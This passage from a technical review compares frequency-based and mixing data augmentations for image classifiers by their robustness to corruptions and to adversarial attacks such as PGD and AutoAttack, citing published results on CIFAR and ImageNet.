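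The ImageNet result is less certain. Chen, Peng and colleagues report a mean corruption error of 65.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with both versions of APR, compared with 68.4% for AugMix. Yucel and colleagues list 68.9% for the same APR method, and Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, list 72.7%. The three APR figures vary by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than the 3.4-point gap between APR and AugMix in the original comparison, so small differences in corruption error between frequency methods are weak evidence that one is better.

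Robustness to corruptions does not imply robustness to attacks, because an attacker can change phase as well as amplitude. Adding −1, 1, −1, 1 to the row 7, 3, 1, 3 gives 6, 4, 0, 4, whose coefficients are 14, 6 and −2. Every amplitude is the same, but the crests and troughs of the highest-frequency wave have changed places. Reversing a wave takes a change twice as strong as the wave, so the weak waves at high frequencies need the smallest changes. APR trains a network to depend on phase, and nothing in the method would make it resist this change.

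Attacking a network trained with APR but without adversarial training would show how much the gap matters. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran AutoAttack, but on networks that also had adversarial training, as did Yucel and colleagues. *DAT* (Li, 2024) later made amplitude mixing part of adversarial training.

A more recent method chooses the amplitudes to replace by using the gradient, which is also how an attacker finds a network's weak points. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, compute for each wave how fast the loss changes with its amplitude:

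G(u, v) = |∂L/∂A(u, v)|

They convert G into a mixing share D, which is larger for the waves that the network depends on more, and then blend the amplitudes of two pictures:

A_mix(u, v) = (1 − D(u, v))·A₁(u, v) + D(u, v)·A₂(u, v)

The phases again come from the first picture. This method only moves each amplitude towards the amplitude in another picture, whereas an attacker would push it in whichever direction raised the loss. Wang and colleagues designed the method for changes of setting, such as wildlife cameras in new places and tissue slides from new hospitals, and report an average improvement of 5.3% on four such datasets.

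### Swapping frequency bands

HybridAugment is a simpler method that acts on fine detail directly. Yucel and colleagues split each picture into a blurred version and whatever the blur removes:

LF(x) = blur(x)

HF(x) = x − LF(x)

They then add the fine detail of one picture to the blurred version of another:

x̃ = LF(x_i) + HF(x_j), with label y_i

HybridAugment takes the fine detail from a random picture, usually of another class, so the detail no longer helps to predict the label. An earlier method swapped detail only between pictures of the same class, which leaves it as a valid clue. That method's average error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.3%, compared with 18.3% for HybridAugment and 28.3% for ordinary training. When Yucel and colleagues used the label of the high-frequency picture instead of the low-frequency one, performance fell severely.

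The swap is milder than the formula suggests. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its immediate neighbours, with weights taken from a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is half a pixel. Along a row, the pixel gets a weight of 0.787 and each of its two neighbours about 0.107. In a wave that alternates with every pixel, the neighbours have the opposite sign, so the blur keeps 0.787 − 0.213, or about 57%, of the wave. Even the finest stripes in the new picture therefore come more from the labelled picture than from the other one.

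Yucel and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on high frequencies but still use them, because they also help accuracy. On ImageNet, a stronger blur lowered their combined method's mean corruption error from 67.3% to 65.8%, but raised its error on clean images from 23.7% to 25.5%.

That combined method, HybridAugment++, adds APR to the band swap and uses three pictures:

x̃ = APR-P( LF(x_i), x_z ) + HF(x_j), with label y_i

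The first picture supplies the phase of the blurred part and the label, the second supplies the fine detail, and the third supplies the amplitudes of the blurred part. Mixing pictures this way reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C to 14.5%, though clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.3%. Yucel and colleagues then added a single-picture version, which makes the same swaps between altered copies of one picture. Using both versions reduced that error to 8.9% and raised clean accuracy to 95.1%. The single-picture version also rotates, shears and recolours the copies, so the improvement doesn't come from the frequency swap alone.

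### Augmentation with the cosine transform

The DCT turns a row of pixel values into a list of signed coefficients that a trainer can alter. The row 4, 2, 0, 2, for example, becomes 8, 2.61, 2.83 and −1.08. Dropping the last coefficient and transforming back gives about 4.2, 1.5, 0.5, 1.8, a smoother row with the same total brightness. Rescaling multiplies a coefficient by a random factor, so halving the third coefficient of the original list gives the row 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1.5. Quantising rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step, so a step of 3 turns the original list into 9, 3, 3 and 0. JPEG compression also quantises coefficients, usually with larger steps for high frequencies, so it removes mostly fine detail.

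Training on JPEG-compressed pictures should make a network less dependent on the fine detail that compression removes. But researchers who test on ImageNet-C have a reason to avoid it, because JPEG compression is part of the test. Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint about AugMix in *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation*, because its posterised pictures look much like JPEG-compressed ones.

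Hossain and colleagues used DCT augmentation for corruptions that they could not filter out, such as blur. Blur weakens the responses of a network's internal units, but a filter that removed weak responses would also remove useful information about the picture. The augmentation instead trains the network to separate the weak responses of different classes. Noise makes the units respond too strongly, so they also changed the units to damp strong responses. Together, the two changes improved accuracy over the best earlier methods by 5% on CIFAR-10-C and 7.3% on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet.

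Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, used the DCT to extend Mixup. The program draws a cutoff c at random, divides two pictures into frequencies below and above it, and mixes each band with its own weight:

x̃ = Low( λ_L·x₁ + (1 − λ_L)·x₂ ) + High( λ_H·x₁ + (1 − λ_H)·x₂ )

The label depends on how much energy each band usually holds. If e is the low band's share of the energy in natural pictures, the first picture's share of the label is

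e·λ_L + (1 − e)·λ_H

Suppose the low band holds 95% of the energy. A picture of a boathouse supplies 90% of the low band but only 20% of the high band, and a picture of a dog supplies the rest. The boathouse then gets 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5% of the label, although most of the fine detail comes from the picture of the dog. A network that learns these labels should give fine detail little weight, so changing the detail alone should rarely change its prediction.

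On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 78.1% with ordinary training, 67.5% with Mixup and 61.2% with Robustmix. Most of Robustmix's gain over Mixup comes from how it divides the label. When Ngnawé and colleagues kept the same mixed images but divided the label according to the cutoff c instead of the energy share, the error rose to 67.7%.

Removing the high frequencies from test pictures reduced accuracy less with Robustmix than with Mixup. Robustmix also raised accuracy from 15.6% to 26.8% on pictures whose surface texture suggests the wrong class. These results support the claim that a network trained with Robustmix relies less on fine detail.

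Few experiments have tested whether this makes the network harder to attack. The introduction to *Robustmix* claims a gain in adversarial robustness, but the paper's experiments include no attack, and Hossain and colleagues evaluated their method on corrupted pictures. The case for DCT augmentation as a defence therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Suitable attacks are available for testing it, since *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes versions of PGD and AutoAttack that concentrate the perturbation in chosen DCT waves.

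### Adding single waves

The most direct way to vary frequencies is to add a wave to the picture. A Fourier-basis perturbation is one sinusoidal pattern of light and dark stripes:

U(x, y) = a·cos( 2πf·(x·cos ω + y·sin ω) − φ )

Here x and y give the position of a pixel, f is the frequency, ω is the direction of the wave and φ is its phase. The program sets a so that the pattern's L2 norm equals the chosen perturbation strength.

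Vaish and colleagues add a different wave, with a random frequency and direction, to each colour channel. They draw the strength from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak but a few are very strong. These pictures look unnatural and disrupt batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each unit's output using the average and spread of its recent values. Vaish and colleagues therefore keep two sets of these statistics, one for ordinary training pictures and one for pictures with waves, and use only the first set after training. The loss is the average of the losses on the two kinds of picture.

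On CIFAR-10, the separate statistics improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training had 94.15% accuracy on clean pictures and 73.67% on corrupted ones. Training with waves but without separate statistics changed these figures to 92.36% and 83.25%, while using both gave 94.69% and 88.22%. On ImageNet, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 39.2% to 46.2% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean ones.

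Vaish and colleagues call the images with added waves "adversarial", although no attacker chose the waves. To support the name, they compared how an ordinary network represents altered versions of three images. In a two-dimensional plot, the versions with waves were scattered much like those made with the PGD attack, and unlike those made with ordinary augmentations. The similarity is suggestive, but changes that scatter a network's internal values similarly can still need different defences.

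In a further test on waves of each frequency, networks trained with other augmentations were still sensitive to low and middle-to-high frequencies. Adding waves to the training reduced this sensitivity, especially at the higher frequencies. The test uses waves of random strength and no gradients, so it measures robustness to waves and not to an attack such as PGD.

*DFM-X* (Wang, 2023) tries to stop a network from depending on a few frequencies that happen to identify a class by forcing it to use a wider range. Wang reports that the method improves robustness to both common corruptions and adversarial attacks.

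### The attack that tries every wave

The strongest result for frequency augmentation comes from Soklaski and colleagues, who added waves to the operations that AugMix can draw for its chains, such as rotating and posterising. In training, each wave had a strength between 1 and 2 and one of three phases. AugMix's blending and consistency loss stayed the same.

They tested the network against the same attack that AugMix faced, which adds the single most damaging wave to every test picture. The search for that wave covers every frequency and direction, at most 544 waves. It also covers waves with the same sign in all three colour channels and waves whose sign varies between channels. The test waves had a phase not used in training.

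The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 under the worst wave, with the average over all waves in brackets. The second column is calculated from the wave's strength. Guessing among ten classes would produce an error of 90%.

| Strength of the wave | Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary training | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 11/255 | 83% (24%) | 38% (12%) | 8% (6%) |
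| 2 | about 23/255 | 88% (46%) | 83% (28%) | 15% (9%) |
| 3 | about 34/255 | 90% (60%) | 89% (42%) | 27% (13%) |
| 4 | about 45/255 | 90% (68%) | 90% (53%) | 44% (19%) |

At a strength of 1, the attacker gains little by choosing the wave. The network trained with waves misclassified 5.2% of clean pictures, 6% under an average wave and 8% under the worst one.

The protection also extends to waves stronger than those used in training. At a strength of 4, twice the training maximum, the network trained with waves still classified 56% of the pictures correctly under the worst wave, while the network trained with AugMix alone did no better than guessing. Soklaski and colleagues describe waves of this strength as about as disruptive to the eye as the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. But the choice of wave matters again at this strength, since the worst wave causes more than twice as many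 errors as the average one.

AugMix looks fairly robust when the wave's sign is random in each colour channel, as it was in earlier studies, but this test greatly overstates its robustness. Waves with the same sign in all three channels do more damage at high frequencies, and at a strength of 2 some of them caused error rates of around 80% in the AugMix network.

The gain seems to come from the waves themselves rather than from adding more operations to AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix had an error of 10.9%. The error stayed at 10.9% when Soklaski and colleagues added four operations that change colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness, even though these overlap with the test corruptions. It fell to 9.9% when they added waves instead. Each figure is an average over four training runs.

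Part of the reason for the success must be that there are only 544 possible waves to learn. AugMix with waves has ten operations, one of which adds a wave, and draws an average of six per picture, so it adds about 0.6 waves per picture. One pass through 50,000 training pictures then includes about 30,000 waves, an average of 55 for each possible wave, and training makes many passes. The network has therefore trained on almost every wave the attacker could choose, at some strength. This isn't true of an attacker who combines waves or computes a new pattern for each picture.

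The result also holds on CIFAR-100, which is harder because it has 100 classes. Under the worst wave of strength 1, the error rate was 92% with ordinary training, 69% with AugMix and 29% with waves added in training. The network trained with added waves did only about four points worse than it did on clean images. At strength 4, the error rates were 99%, 99% and 69%.

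## The case that augmentation without adversarial training gives little security

Adding waves in training protected a network against an attacker limited to 544 patterns, and CutMix appeared to protect one against an attacker limited to a single gradient step, but real attackers have neither limit. Attacks that use many gradient steps at the usual perturbation budgets reduce the accuracy of networks trained with mixing augmentations to zero or very close to it. The augmentations differ mainly at much smaller budgets, where Mixup and CutMix often do worse than plain flips and crops.

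### How a single step can miss

Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel, by at most one unit up or down. Let the margin be the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so the network is wrong when the margin is negative. Suppose also that the margin depends on the change δ as

margin(δ) = 0.2 − δ + δ²

At δ = 0 the slope is −1, so raising the pixel lowers the margin. FGSM therefore raises the pixel by the full budget, to δ = 1, where the margin is back at 0.2 and the label is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches margins of 0.11, 0.04 and then −0.01, so it fools the network on the third step. Every δ between about 0.28 and 0.72 gives an adversarial example, but FGSM's single step skips that range.

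This is gradient masking caused by a bend in the loss surface. PGD can fail too, if the slope at the starting point leads into a shallow dip while the adversarial examples lie in the opposite direction. This can happen unintentionally, because any change to the training images or labels can alter the shape of the loss surface.

A defence that stops FGSM but not PGD may still have done some good. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, distinguish between removing some of the adversarial perturbations, so that only a stronger attack finds the rest, and removing none but making them harder to find.

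### Checks that expose gradient masking

The simplest check is to run PGD for more steps. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 attacked on ImageNet at 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.70% after five steps, 34.19% after ten, 32.47% after 50 and 32.26% after 100. Accuracy had almost stopped falling, but AutoAttack reduced it to 26.41%, so a plateau shows only that this version of PGD has reached its limit.

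Restarting the attack from random points inside the budget helps when the original starting point leads to a poor local optimum. Raising the budget tests whether the attack works. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still well above chance at that budget, the attack is failing.

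Another check is to run an attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients, either by querying the network or by transferring adversarial examples from a substitute network. If the white-box attack causes fewer errors than this one, the gradients it uses are probably misleading.

Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*, ran tests that allow part of this comparison for CutMix. They attacked ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at 8/255 with white-box FGSM and with PGD examples computed on each of two substitutes, a ResNet-50 trained from a different random start and the larger ResNet-152.

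| Training | White-box FGSM | PGD from another ResNet-50 | PGD from a ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.34% | 40.74% | 46.01% |
| CutMix | 40.89% | 43.38% | 51.06% |
| CutMix with three pictures | 32.90% | 43.63% | 51.73% |

CutMix raised accuracy by 26.55 points under FGSM but by only 2.64 and 5.05 points under the two transferred attacks. It also raised clean accuracy by 2.28 points, which could account for most of the 2.64-point gain. Mixing three images instead of two lowered accuracy by eight points under FGSM but raised it slightly under both transferred attacks, so the FGSM score seems to measure something that the transferred-attack scores do not.

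Jeong and colleagues read these results as a real gain in robustness. Gradient masking would also explain why knowing the CutMix network's weights gave the FGSM attacker almost no advantage over attackers using a substitute model. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the white-box attacker took one step and the others took many. White-box PGD on the same networks would have shown this, but Jeong and colleagues did not run it. Uddin and colleagues also relied on FGSM, as does *Improving Model Generalization by Agreement of Learned Representations from Data Augmentation* (2021) for its white-box tests of CutMix.

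### What many-step attacks do to augmented networks

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) tested CIFAR networks against 20-step PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. The baseline networks used random crops and flips, and the others each added one method to those. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Cutout | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | PixMix |
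|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 7.1% |

Cutout, Mixup and CutMix all did slightly worse than crops and flips alone. AugMix and PixMix did better, but even models trained with PixMix, the best of them, still misclassified more than four in five adversarial images on CIFAR-10. The error rates Islam and colleagues report for Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix are identical to the CIFAR-100 results here, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

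On ImageNet, the same attack at 2/255 reduced accuracy to zero for every method, including CutMix and AugMix. Yun and colleagues measured 31.0% accuracy for CutMix under FGSM at 8/255. Any change within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so a network with no accuracy at the smaller budget has none at the larger one. The two CutMix networks were separate ResNet-50s with different training schedules, but that is unlikely to account for 31 points. A stronger attack than FGSM would probably have removed most or all of the accuracy that Yun and colleagues measured.

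Augmentation also gave little security in tests at the standard attack budgets. Olivier and Raj trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and other augmentations, and attacked them at 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5. None of the networks kept any accuracy. Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Mixup, CutMix and RandAug, which applies random distortions such as rotation. Its accuracy was 76.8% on clean images and 0% under attack at 4/255.

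At a much smaller budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the transformer kept 22.1% and a ResNet-50 trained without those augmentations kept 17.8%. The 4.3-point gap may come from the augmentation or the type of network.

Published tests of AugMix against strong attacks are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues left out its consistency loss in the PixMix tests because it needs at least three times the memory. That loss is the part of AugMix most likely to smooth the network's responses, so the full method might do better than 13.2% at 2/255.

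The evidence on frequency augmentation alone is even thinner, because the papers on APR, HybridAugment++ and Robustmix report no strong attack on a network trained without adversarial examples. The failures of Mixup and CutMix make it likely that frequency augmentation would fail too, but they don't prove it.

### Testing each augmentation on its own

At the usual perturbation budgets every network scores about zero, so comparing augmentations requires a weaker attack. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic comparison of this kind in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They had noticed that earlier papers always combined a new augmentation with classical ones, such as flips and rotations, and applied it to a single fixed share of the training images, so it was unclear which ingredient affected robustness.

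They tested Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, Manifold Mixup and a method that replaces a training picture with one of the same class generated by a diffusion model (a network that makes pictures by gradually removing noise). Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal representations of two pictures and also blends their labels. Their classical augmentation combined random crops, horizontal flips, rotations and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation.

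For each method, they trained ResNet-18 networks at ten augmentation probabilities, from 0.1 to 1.0, and averaged three runs at each. They repeated this with the classical changes added to half of the pictures. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but had diffusion pictures only for CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a step size of one fifth of the budget. For the main experiments, they chose budgets just large enough to show differences, 0.1 in L2 and 1/255 in L-infinity.

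The table gives their verdicts relative to a network trained with no augmentation at all.

| Augmentation | Robustness, used alone | Clean accuracy, used alone | Robustness, with classical changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | much lower | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Manifold Mixup | much lower | much higher | slightly higher |
| CutMix | much lower | much higher | slightly higher |
| Cutout | slightly lower | slightly higher | much higher |
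| Diffusion pictures | about the same | much lower | slightly higher |
| Classical changes only | much higher | much higher | – |

CutMix alone made the network more accurate on clean pictures but easier to attack. The combinations all beat the network with no augmentation, but the classical changes alone did at least as well. Adding Mixup or CutMix to the classical changes reduced the gain from large to slight. The PixMix tests showed the same pattern on a different network and at a larger budget, where crops and flips did better alone than with Mixup or CutMix.

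The more often the trainer applied Mixup or CutMix, the easier the network was to attack, while Cutout gave much the same result at every probability. Two papers that test CutMix at different probabilities can therefore report effects of different sizes without either being wrong.

The weakness of the attack explains the FGSM results better than the use of classical augmentations does. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the gains reported for newer augmentations come from the classical ones used alongside them, but this can't fully explain these results. If the ordinary network was also trained with crops and flips, as is usual, they can't account for the difference between it and the CutMix network.

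An earlier study from the same institute, *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), compared Mixup, classical augmentation and images from a generative network, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and PGD with 10 and 100 steps. Mixup lowered clean error but produced the highest error under attack, while the generated images produced the lowest. The study suggests that augmentation can backfire when the extra images crowd around examples that a limited network can't get right. Training then gives those examples too much weight, and the network may misclassify others that it had got right.

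### How high the error stays

"Much higher" robustness is relative. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measure the risk under attack, which is the share of test images misclassified after the attack, including those the network also got wrong without it. The scales of their plots show the approximate range of this risk across all the training methods.

| Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 0.1 | 50% to 90% | 70% to 95% |
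| L-infinity 1/255 | 60% to 95% | 84% to 100% |
| L-infinity 2/255 | 88% to 100% | 95% to 100% |
| L-infinity 4/255 | 98% to 100% | 99.5% to 100% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 99.75% to 100% | 99.98% to 100% |

Even when an attack could change each stored brightness value by at most one step (1/255), the network trained with the best method misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. At the standard budget of 8/255, the best and worst methods differ by at most a quarter of a percentage point, so the ranking of augmentations has no practical meaning there, although it is real at the small budgets.

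The study did not use AutoAttack, but its conclusion that the risk is high still holds because a stronger attack could only raise the measured risk. AutoAttack might change the ranking of the methods if PGD failed more often on some networks than on others. The experiments also cover only one type of network and leave out AugMix and every frequency augmentation.

The weight decay in the 2024 study may have put Mixup at a disadvantage. Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, and the study used a strength of 0.0005 for every network. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced it to 0.0001 for Mixup in their PixMix experiments. The higher setting might help to explain why Mixup lowered clean accuracy in the study when it usually raises it. It can't explain the result for CutMix, which did raise clean accuracy.

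### Roughness and spuriousness

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues proposed two measures to explain why some augmentations do harm. The first, roughness, is the chance that a random change of fixed size alters the predicted class:

roughness = average over pictures x and random points y of [ f(x) ≠ f(y) ]

The bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Each point y lies exactly ε from x. Using only the surface of the ball loses almost nothing, because in 3,072 dimensions a ball with 99% of the radius has less than a ten-trillionth of the volume.

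Networks with rougher decision functions tended to be at greater risk under attack. Those trained with Mixup and CutMix had the roughest functions, and those trained with classical augmentations had among the smoothest. But roughness and risk differed greatly in size. In the main CIFAR-10 plots, random changes altered the prediction roughly 0.3% to 1% of the time, while PGD with an L2 budget of 0.1 fooled the same networks on 50% to 90% of images.

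The roughness study compared only networks without adversarial training, so the correlation may not hold for networks trained in other ways. Olivier and Raj cite 2022 work by Robey and colleagues, which found that robustness to most random perturbations is largely unrelated to robustness to attacks.

The second measure, spuriousness, assesses whether augmented training pictures resemble a non-robust version of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues made in earlier research. That version keeps features that an ordinary network uses, which predict the label well but mean nothing to a person and are easy for an attacker to change. Ilyas and colleagues also made a robust version, which keeps mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses.

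Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from each set and 10,000 augmented pictures. They passed all the pictures through a trained network, reduced the network's 124,928 internal values for each picture to 100, and found each augmented picture's nearest neighbour.

| Augmentation | Nearest to another augmented picture | Nearest to the robust set | Nearest to the non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
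| Classical | 77.8% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Cutout | 61.8% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion pictures | 43.4% | 17.7% | 38.8% |
| Mixup | 27.5% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CutMix | 16.2% | 30.1% | 53.7% |

Mixup and CutMix images were most often nearest to the non-robust set, which fits their poor results, but CutMix images were also most often nearest to the robust set. Much of this pattern may arise because classically augmented images resemble one another, so fewer of them have a nearest neighbour in either the robust or the non-robust set. Dividing the non-robust share by the robust share gives 1.5 for classical augmentation, 1.8 for CutMix, 2.7 for Mixup and 2.8 for Cutout. If this ratio predicted harm, Cutout would be the most harmful of the four, but it lowered robustness only slightly. Spuriousness is therefore weak evidence about what causes the loss of robustness.

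### The reply: fewer perturbations succeed

Olivier and Raj object that a defence could remove 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every picture and still have a robust accuracy of 0%. They propose adversarial sparsity, which measures how hard it is for an attacker to find a perturbation that works.

For L2 attacks, the program picks a random direction in the space of possible perturbations. It then runs PGD only on perturbations that use the full budget and lie within an angle α of that direction. It widens the angle when PGD fails and narrows it when PGD succeeds, until it finds the smallest angle that contains an adversarial perturbation. Sparsity is the average of this angle over 100 random directions and the first 1,000 test images on which the network can be fooled. A larger angle means that adversarial perturbations are rarer.

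For L-infinity attacks, the program starts with a random pattern that moves every pixel value up or down by the full 8/255. PGD can then reset a limited number of randomly chosen values, and the program records how many it needs. In both cases the attacker has a strong method but a restricted area to search.

The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include RICAP, which crops four pictures and fits the pieces together into one.

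| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 sparsity (radians) | L-infinity sparsity (values out of 3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| Crop and resize | 93.7% | 0.225 | 64.0 |
| Cutout | 94.2% | 0.225 | 62.2 |
| Mixup | 93.8% | 0.157 | 71.1 |
| CutMix | 94.6% | 0.185 | 50.8 |
| RICAP | 92.2% | 0.272 | 105 |

Olivier and Raj conclude that augmentation can increase robustness without adversarial training, and that CutMix is the only exception. But Mixup is also an exception in their figures, where it lowered L2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.157. When they applied Mixup to only half of the images, L2 sparsity was 0.202. CutMix also did better when applied to half of the images, with 0.202 and 57.0. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues likewise found that these two methods do more harm the more often they are used in training.

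Cropping and resizing alone did as well as Cutout and better than CutMix on both measures. RICAP is the only method in the table that clearly beat cropping and resizing on both. The reply therefore provides evidence for some augmentations, but little for CutMix.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Olivier and Raj give a margin of error of ±0.002 for L2 sparsity, but this covers only the choice of random directions. The angle also varies between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.144 for the network without augmentation. Over 1,000 pictures, this adds an uncertainty of about ±0.009, which is larger than the 0.005 difference between CutMix and no augmentation. The differences for RICAP and cropping are much larger.

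Sparsity can also help detect gradient masking. A defence that removes some perturbations should raise sparsity even if robust accuracy stays at zero, while one that only hides them should raise neither. Olivier and Raj applied this test to JPEG compression of attacked images, a defence that stronger attacks had already defeated. L-infinity sparsity rose from 56.8 to 80.9, which suggests some real protection, but L2 sparsity fell to 0.161.

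CutMix fails the same test. It had the best FGSM result in Yun and colleagues' comparison, but its accuracy against stronger attacks at 8/255 is zero, and it has the lowest L-infinity sparsity in the table. Olivier and Raj expect this pattern from a defence that makes perturbations harder to find without removing them.

The test's weakness is that it uses PGD to measure sparsity. If an augmentation interferes with PGD, the search needs a wider area and sparsity looks higher than it is. For JPEG compression, Olivier and Raj avoided this problem by attacking through a version of the compression with usable gradients, but an augmented network has no separate step to replace. Low scores, such as CutMix's, are therefore more trustworthy than high ones, such as RICAP's.

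### What rarity is worth against an attacker who searches

A rough calculation turns the L2 figures into distances. Near a picture, treat the boundary between two classes as flat and at a distance d. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest route to that boundary. A perturbation of length ε that lies within an angle α of the random direction can therefore move at most ε·sin α along the shortest route, and it reaches the boundary when

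ε · sin α = d

With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.180, d is about 0.09. This agrees with the results of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, whose attacks with a budget of 0.1 fooled most networks on most pictures. For RICAP, d is about 0.13. The augmentation has moved the boundary almost 50% farther away, but the usual attack budget of 0.5 is still nearly four times what the attack needs.

Adversarial training produces much higher values. A ResNet-18 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 67.3% accuracy at the same L2 budget. Even on the images where an attack succeeded, its sparsity was 0.553, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.26.

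The L-infinity figures can be read as a count. Olivier and Raj show that if k successful patterns are scattered evenly among all those that move every value up or down by the full budget, the expected sparsity is roughly

n − log₂ k

where n is the number of pixel values. Each extra unit of sparsity then means half as many successful patterns. RICAP raised sparsity by about 48, which would leave only one successful pattern in every 280 trillion. But about 2²⁹⁶⁷ would remain, and an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't have to find them by chance. Real adversarial perturbations are not scattered evenly, so the count is only an illustration, but it explains how a huge reduction can leave robust accuracy at 0%.

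The rarity of adversarial perturbations may matter more when something limits the attacker's search for them. Olivier and Raj suggest that a partial defence could help outside the laboratory, where perturbations are harder to craft, or when combined with another defence that removes different perturbations. Neither case applies to an attacker who has the weights and can change every pixel. Against such an attacker, every augmented network that Olivier and Raj tested failed on every picture.

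## The case that CutMix and AugMix strengthen adversarial training

Without adversarial training, CutMix and AugMix leave a classifier with almost no accuracy under a strong attack at the usual budgets. Adversarially trained networks still classify about half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under such an attack at 8/255, and augmentation might raise that figure. Adversarial training needs many more pictures than ordinary training, and augmentation can produce an almost unlimited number of variations on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. However, the first researchers to combine augmentation with adversarial training found little or no benefit.

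### Robust overfitting and the early failures

*Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) gives a clear example of robust overfitting. A PreAct ResNet-18 adversarially trained on flipped and cropped CIFAR-10 images reached a peak accuracy of 48.21% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 42.46% by the end of training. Clean accuracy rose from 82.50% to 83.99% over the same period, so someone monitoring only clean accuracy would have missed the decline.

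The fall usually begins shortly after the trainer lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Rice, Wong and Kolter proposed early stopping as a remedy in 2020. The trainer sets some pictures aside, measures robust accuracy on them at intervals, and keeps the weights that scored highest.

Rice and colleagues also tried Cutout and Mixup. Both slowed the decline, but neither reached a clearly higher peak than random cropping with early stopping, and Mixup's gain was under 0.4 points. Separate groups led by Gowal and Wu reached the same conclusion that year. Real images worked much better. Rebuffi and colleagues show that adding 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 to the training data eliminates robust overfitting. A shortage of images is evidently part of the problem, so it was puzzling that augmented images were such a poor substitute.

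### CutMix with weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation became useful once they combined it with weight averaging. After each training step, the program updates a running average of the weights:

θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

Training continues to adjust θ, while testing uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, the weights from 1,000 steps ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones. Rebuffi and colleagues used a batch size of 512, so 1,000 steps is about ten passes through the training images.

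Weight averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting, because overfitted weights gradually replace the older, better ones in the average. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most when robust accuracy stays level late in training. They tested this with Mixup. Without averaging, a Mixup network reached a lower peak robust accuracy than a network trained with crops alone, but its robust accuracy did not fall afterwards. With averaging, the Mixup network overtook the crops-only network.

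For their main experiments they used TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training with the loss

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL[ f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ]

The first term is the usual loss on the picture before the attack. The second measures how far an attacker can shift the predicted probabilities, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The picture x has already been mixed by CutMix before it is attacked. The reverse order worked significantly worse, because pasting a patch into an attacked picture destroys part of the perturbation and weakens the attack.

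The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with weight averaging. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a family of larger networks; the first number is the depth and the second is the width multiplier. The robust accuracies come from a combination of attacks that gave almost the same results as AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean, crops only | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crops only | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
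| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

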